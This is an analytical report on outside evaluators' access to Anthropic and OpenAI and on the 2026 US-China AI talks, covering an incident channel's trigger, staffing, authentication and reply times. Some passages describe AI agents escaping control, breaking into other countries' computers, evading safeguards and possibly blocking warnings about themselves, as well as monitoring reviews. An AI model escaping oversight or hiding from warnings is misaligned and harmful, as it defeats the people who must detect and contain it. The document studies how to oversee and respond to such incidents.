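Anthropic announced its own terms with METR in October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. The six are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the six as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

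Anthropic gives METR much more access than its other evaluators. The company is setting up three levels of access, and in October METR was the only evaluator at the highest. At the lowest level, evaluators study a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report on these terms. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic may redact parts of their reports.

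The two developers therefore differ mainly in how they treat METR. OpenAI's evaluators each examine one question or one training run, while METR can examine Anthropic's models, incidents and practices generally. OpenAI works closely with more evaluators, which could produce deeper findings on particular questions. But if the evaluators examine only agreed subjects, they may miss problems that fall outside them.

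### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

METR accepts free use of developers' models but no payment, as it did in the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's general approach to outside assessments. According to a summary by the marketing company Stan Ventures, OpenAI offers assessors money or computing power, and the amount does not depend on the results. This removes the most direct incentive to please the company, but an evaluator that displeases a developer still may not get access next time.

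Thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An evaluator that might sell itself to a company it examines has a reason to stay on good terms with that company. But turning down that much money suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

Both developers choose their own evaluators. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which government inspectors work permanently inside the largest banks, but a bank cannot choose its inspectors or send them away. Even so, when David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, reviewed bank supervision at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in 2009, he found that its staff were too deferential to the banks they supervised. METR has one advantage over bank inspectors, who must normally keep their findings confidential.

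METR took some time to win the right to publish. When METR (2026) reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. After a pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring system in July and August, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood Research agreed to publish only a broad summary. CNA notes that the two organizations could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

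Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over evaluators' publications. Anthropic then became more flexible, and under the final agreement it cannot veto METR's findings and can require only narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Altman's and Amodei's pledges had probably strengthened METR's bargaining position, because a company that had just promised full access would have been embarrassed if a well-known evaluator withdrew.

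Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is more restrictive. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that nobody reviewed the monitoring alerts for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it from other evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say the company declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it cannot tell readers what the engineer said. OpenAI may also withhold information for security reasons, to protect intellectual property or because it is technically infeasible to provide, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavorable, but outsiders would struggle to tell why something was withheld.

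What an evaluator can publish also depends on what employees dare to tell it. In early October OpenAI fired three safety employees, Balesni, Wang and Tomek Korbak, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes Balesni, who said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. He denied sharing intellectual property. OpenAI said the three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns.

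The public evidence is not enough to tell who is right. But an employee who hears both accounts may decide to tell evaluators as little as possible. Written rules on what staff may disclose would help them speak openly, as would private interviews, which METR has proposed. OpenAI makes such openness harder by choosing whom Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names.

If an evaluator objects to what it finds, its main power is to publicize the objection. The reported terms do not let METR or Apollo stop a training run or delay a release. METR could stop working with Anthropic in protest, but it would then no longer be able to observe the problem. A standards body could give such an objection more weight by requiring members to answer it publicly within a fixed time.

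Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation is not independent if OpenAI has the final say over much of what evaluators examine. The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI, but METR also wants access comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Full access would also leave evaluators with more records than they could easily read themselves. The team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had so many records that it relied heavily on AI agents to analyze them. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

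## The United States and China, 2023 to December 2026

Coordination with other governments was the last of Dario Amodei's three steps for slowing AI development, and for American developers China's government matters most. The United States and China have discussed AI since 2023, with a long gap in the middle. In September 2026 they agreed to set up an incident channel, a standing line for warning each other of serious AI incidents, but they have since published very little about how it would work.

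### From Woodside to Beijing

In November 2023, President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments should talk about AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for what Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes as the first AI dialogue between the two governments. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on China's technology companies. They issued no joint text.

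Six months later, in Peru, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their readouts, the summaries they publish after a meeting. The statement had no means of verification, but it probably required little concession from either country, since neither was known to be planning to let a machine make that decision.

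The official talks then stopped for about two years, according to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. They resumed when President Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, weeks after the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials. Fudan University cites a Reuters report that Trump's diplomatic team wanted a formal way to communicate about AI and avoid accidental conflict. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

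Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for Washington, said that month that he didn't think they would take place if China were ahead in AI. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* also quotes his plan to put in "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and then "roll those out to the world". His remarks gave Chinese commentators a reason to suspect that Washington wanted to write the rules alone.

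Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts of the May summit and found "a mutually useful ambiguity". Both governments claimed stability but meant different things by it. The same method is useful for the next summit, where the two governments' texts are close enough to compare line by line.

### The September readouts

In July, Reuters reported that the two governments planned to hold AI talks before Xi's visit to Washington in September. The talks would be the first under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Officials had a fixed date to work toward and a concrete subject to discuss, the summer's agent break-ins. Bessent focused on the incident channel when he met Chinese officials the weekend before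 the summit (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its account late on the 25th, and China published its own on the 26th. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American wording, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese text.

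| Item | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | The countries "agreed to establish" one for "SI incidents" | The countries "agree to establish" one for "AI incidents" |
| Dialogue | The countries "established" it | The sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject of the dialogue | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
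| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |

Both governments describe the channel in substantially the same way, which is the best evidence that they made this promise. Neither claims that the channel already exists. The American wording presents the dialogue as a completed step, while the Chinese wording presents it as something the two sides still have to do, though both governments had already agreed in May to hold one.

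The United States and China use different terms for the technology, and the two terms may not cover the same things. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", and Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the term. China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept writing "AI". This was a polite way to decline the term without contradicting Trump. When the leaders agreed on a channel for "SI incidents", the American side had no official definition of SI. Four days after the summit, Trump ordered agencies to propose a federal definition.

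The November dates also differ slightly, so a meeting in October would have satisfied the American text but not the Chinese one. Neither text defines "exchange", which could mean anything from a week of expert talks to a few minutes of conversation between the presidents.

The two leaders had also described the goal differently before the talks ended. Trump said he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China did too, while Xi called for keeping AI under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi also told Trump that the countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI rather than guard against each other, as the Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’* reports. China has long objected to American chip controls, so the remark can be read as a request to loosen them. Neither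 readout links the controls to the channel.

### Bessent's speech and the new chip controls

On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the two sides to use the next summit, in Shenzhen, to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and ways of keeping human judgment in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also confirmed the plan for a direct line for alerts and warned against illusions about the countries' differences. He made no commitment to limit the technology, according to World Journal's *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想*.

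EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary of the dialogue did not list testing before release or human authority over decisions. These were therefore American expectations rather than agreed topics. It is also unclear how much Washington could share about testing, because the administration's test of hacking ability is classified and the administration has not published the framework it presented to developers in August. Officials could still compare published methods, such as those for telling whether an agent refused a harmful task or failed at it.

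On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the new limits also cover overseas data centers where Chinese companies can rent computing power. The H200 was the most advanced Nvidia chip China could still buy with a license, and Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few because they were trying to build their own.

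American politics may explain the timing better than a bargaining tactic does. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes a divided cabinet, with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in favor of selling chips to China and Bessent more hawkish. In Putnam's terms, the administration was bargaining at home and abroad in the same week.

The summit went ahead anyway. Dylan Loh, a political scientist in Singapore, had predicted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that the Nvidia affair would not dominate the agenda. Bessent later said it had not come up in the leaders' meeting. The chip dispute did not prevent talks about AI safety, but it may have limited them, because a government that expects new restrictions has little reason to reveal how its models work.

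### What came out of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Two days earlier, the governments had still not announced a separate date for the AI exchange due that month. If they counted the leaders' meeting as that exchange, AI took up only part of the hour, because the leaders also discussed trade and Iran.

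Both sides report one general point. According to Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should cooperate against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. Bessent had made a similar point about human judgment in New York, and Xi had already said much the same at the White House in September.

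Bessent is the only source for the stronger claim, that the presidents agreed on human involvement in military decisions. He told CNBC this on 20 November and called it one of the main achievements of the trip. The passage that Rediff quotes from Xinhua does not mention the military. Bessent's account may still be true, since a readout can omit something both leaders said, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the 2024 statement about nuclear weapons, which both governments published.

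Even Bessent's account varies. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The broadest version would cover a ship's defenses automatically firing at an incoming missile, while the narrowest would cover only the order that starts an operation, after which machines could choose the targets. "Involved" is also vague, because it could describe an officer who spends an hour reviewing a plan or one who has two seconds to press a button.

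Trump announced the other result at a White House briefing the same day. He said superintelligence "may be too super", so he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) adds that Trump said the leaders had shared an interest in superintelligence, without defining it.

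The announcement was still a change for Trump, who had argued for years that restrictions would help China. Shortly before, he had told CBS that he didn't mind guardrails so long as they did not leave America in second place. Events at home may also have influenced him. KJZZ reports that he had replaced the White House's cyber director because of growing technology outages in the United States. But "joint guardrails" have been deferred, with no date and no body to work on them, so they are even less concrete than the channel, which both governments have at least described in writing.

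### What a usable incident channel must specify

After agreeing to set up a channel, the two governments would still have most of the work to do. Before the Shenzhen summit, the investor Stephen Wu told AFP that the real questions were whether the text defined an incident and "who sits at each end". The table lists six things the governments would have to settle.

| Element | Question to settle | Public as of late November 2026 |
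|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which incidents require a warning? | "Serious" incidents, according to Bessent, with no definition |
| Staffing | Who sends and answers messages in each capital? | Not public |
| Authentication | How does the recipient know a message is genuine? | Not public |
| Content | What must a first warning contain? | Not public |
| Reply time | How soon must the other side respond? | Bessent expects swift warnings, but no deadline for a reply is public |
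| False or strategic alerts | What discourages mistaken or dishonest warnings? | Not public |

**Trigger.** According to Arab48, Bessent gave two examples before the September summit: AI agents that escape control and cyberattacks by nonstate actors. Tsinghua CISS, a security research center in Beijing, proposes organizing the dialogue around three kinds of risk from the International AI Safety Report: misuse by nonstate actors, malfunctions, and systemic risks. Bessent's examples fit the first two, so the two sides may be closer on the trigger than their silence suggests.

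Requiring a warning for every loss of control would produce too many warnings. Most of the 80-odd cases OpenAI reported to California's attorney general, for example, probably had nothing to do with China. A narrower rule could require a warning only when an agent reaches computers in the other country, or seems likely to.

Bessent described the channel as a way for a government to report a serious incident involving "its" models, but that government may not know about the incident. If criminals in a third country downloaded a Chinese open-weight model and used it to attack an American hospital, the developer could not see what they were doing, and Beijing would have nothing to report until the victim told it. The two governments would therefore need to use the channel for questions and requests for help as well as warnings.

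Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has a single institution that can test models and also has authority over national security and diplomacy. In Washington, the Treasury leads the talks, CAISI tests models with developers' consent, and the NSA decides which models to classify as hacking risks. If an engineer calls from Washington and a diplomat answers in Beijing, either may need hours to find a colleague who understands the message. OpenAI's warning to Australia took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, even though the company was dealing with a friendly government.

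A channel also fails if one side refuses to answer. Beijing suspended military contacts with Washington in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. While contacts were suspended, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the US shot down a Chinese balloon. The governments agreed to restore contacts in November 2023, but UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that the channel saw little use afterwards. The two militaries opened a new round of talks on crisis communication on 2 and 3 November 2026. An AI channel would be safer if both governments promised to keep it open during other disputes, though that promise would be hard to enforce.

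Recognizing a voice is no longer good evidence of who is speaking, because AI can imitate voices convincingly. The US and Chinese governments could exchange digital keys in person and sign every message with them, much as Washington and Moscow passed the hotline's encoding tapes through their embassies. They would also need a connection separate from ordinary government networks. Otherwise, an AI agent that had broken into one of those networks might be able to read or block a warning about itself.

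A first warning needs to help the recipient find the problem. It could give the time of the break-in, the computers the agent reached, the network addresses it worked from, whether it is still active, and what the sender is doing to stop it. None of this requires the sender to reveal the model's design. A description of how the agent got past its safeguards would be more sensitive and can usually wait. The sender should also state whether any government agency ordered or knew of the activity, which the other side will most want to know.

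An invented case shows how confirming an incident and agreeing on a message can delay a warning. An American AI agent escapes and enters the computers of a Chinese port. The port's staff notice at 9:00, and officials in Beijing plan to meet at 15:00 to decide how to respond. The developer discovers the escape at 10:00 and spends two hours confirming it. American officials then spend four hours agreeing on a message, so the warning arrives at 16:00, an hour after the meeting was due to start. If the developer had passed on an unconfirmed notice at once, and American officials had sent a standard form within an hour, Beijing would have had the warning by 11:00.

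The two governments could set one deadline for confirming receipt, perhaps half an hour, and a longer one for a full answer. Without confirmation, the sender cannot tell whether the recipient is investigating or never saw the message.

Domestic law would limit the channel's speed. China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within one hour and most other network operators to do so within four hours. The rules mainly cover problems in an operator's own systems, so Beijing would probably learn that a Chinese port had been attacked sooner than it would learn that a Chinese AI agent had escaped into someone else's network. American developers have no comparable federal duty to report.

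A government could issue a false warning to disguise an attack it had ordered, or to make its rival shut down a network or reveal what its defenders can detect. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article quoted by The Straits Times, LaRoche wrote that it was unclear how either government would convince the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway".

A hypothetical example shows how the rules could help. Suppose that of 100 AI-driven break-ins, 20 are accidents and 80 are deliberate attacks by a foreign government. The responsible government sends an honest warning after every accident and a false one after 30% of attacks. The victim then receives 20 honest warnings and 24 false ones, so only about 45% of the warnings are true.

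Suppose a warning counts only if the sender lists the affected computers and the activity stops within an hour. An attacker would then gain much less from lying. If only 5% of attackers still lied, there would be 4 false warnings, and a warning would be true 83% of the time. But some governments with a real accident might not be able to meet these conditions. If only half could, the victim would get 10 honest warnings and 4 false ones. The share of true warnings would fall to 71%, and the victim would get no valid warning of the other ten accidents.

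A sender could also immediately give the other side a digital fingerprint of its logs, a short code calculated from their contents. The sender could keep the logs secret and show selected parts later. The fingerprint would reveal any later changes, because it would no longer match the logs, but it could not prove that the logs were accurate to begin with.

### How ambitious the talks should be

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, published by Brookings, favors regular contact between technical experts in the main government agencies and says these exchanges should not involve trading concessions. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, suggests beginning with technical information that does not reveal sensitive details. This approach would not require either leader to overcome domestic opposition first, and experts who already know each other may respond faster in an emergency.

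The industry analyst Paul Triolo wants the dialogue to go further. He thinks it could become a crisis mechanism in which the governments define red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft and use by third parties. Brookings considers this too much to expect from the next phase. Model theft is particularly awkward because Washington already accuses Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their answers. A government is unlikely to use a warning line to tell a rival about misconduct it blames on that rival.

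One weakness in the case for modest talks is that governments can easily cancel talks that settle nothing. The Geneva meeting in 2024 was modest, and no second one followed for two years. Experts can build a habit of talking only if their governments let them keep meeting.

Supporters of a verified agreement can argue that the most important promises mean little without a way to check them. The military agreement, as Bessent described it, is an example, because a software update could let a weapon operate without human approval the day after an inspector confirmed that the weapon required it. Limits on training very large models might be easier to check, since big data centers use a lot of power and inspectors could count their chips. The two countries would also need a way to check compliance if they ever agreed to slow development, as Amodei hopes.

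Export controls on chips may make China's AI both weaker and harder to monitor. If Chinese developers bought most of their advanced chips from Nvidia, its sales records would give Washington a rough count of China's computing power. The more they rely on chips made in China, the less of that computing power the records cover. This is a drawback for anyone who wants verification, though supporters of the controls can reply that a weaker competitor is safer than a well-monitored strong one.

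The prospects for a verified agreement look poor. Chan called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Inspections would expose trade and military secrets, a concern that helped defeat the biological weapons protocol in 2001. A treaty would also need 67 votes in the US Senate. But Chan thinks Trump has more freedom to approve talks because he is confident in America's lead.

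Opponents worry that talks help a rival. A shared testing method shows which abilities American officials fear, and a frank warning shows what an American model can do and where its safeguards failed. Talks may also give Beijing regular chances to ask for looser chip controls. Bessent himself argued after Shenzhen that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models already used in cyberattacks.

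Asia Times (2026) reports that many Chinese commentators believed Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was pulling ahead, and that they expected more chip restrictions regardless. When Amodei called for slower development, Trump described fears like his as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese-backed media treated them as fearmongering to help America. The accusations cannot both be right about which country would gain, and neither government has published an estimate that would settle the question.

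How much the talks help a rival depends mostly on what the parties exchange. A list of compromised computers is valuable to the victim and reveals little about the model. A rival could use detailed tests of a model's hacking or biological weapons abilities to develop those abilities as well as detect them. This is a reason to start with the incident channel and be more careful about sharing testing practices, even though Bessent presented the two together.

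### Miami and the trade truce

Trump and Xi were due to meet in December at the G20 summit in Miami, their fourth meeting of the year and the last expected before the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Around the time of the September summit, the two governments had extended the truce by two months from its original end date of 10 November. They also agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, but CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) described the tariff deal as unfinished after the Shenzhen meeting and named the chip curbs as another test of the relationship.

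Neither government has made the incident channel depend on the truce, but the two are linked in practice because Bessent handles both and the presidents discuss both in the same short meetings. The trade deadline could help the channel if the leaders want an easy success to announce. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that both sides may prefer to start with something relatively easy, but he gave farm trade as an example and counted AI among the contentious issues. Officials busy with tariffs until 10 January may also have little time to decide who answers an alert at night.

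If the truce collapses, Beijing could suspend the AI talks, as it suspended military contacts in 2022. A suspension would do less damage if the two sides had already trained staff, tested keys and agreed on a form, because they could then restart the channel within hours of deciding to reopen it. If they had only mentioned the channel in their readouts, they would still have to set it up.
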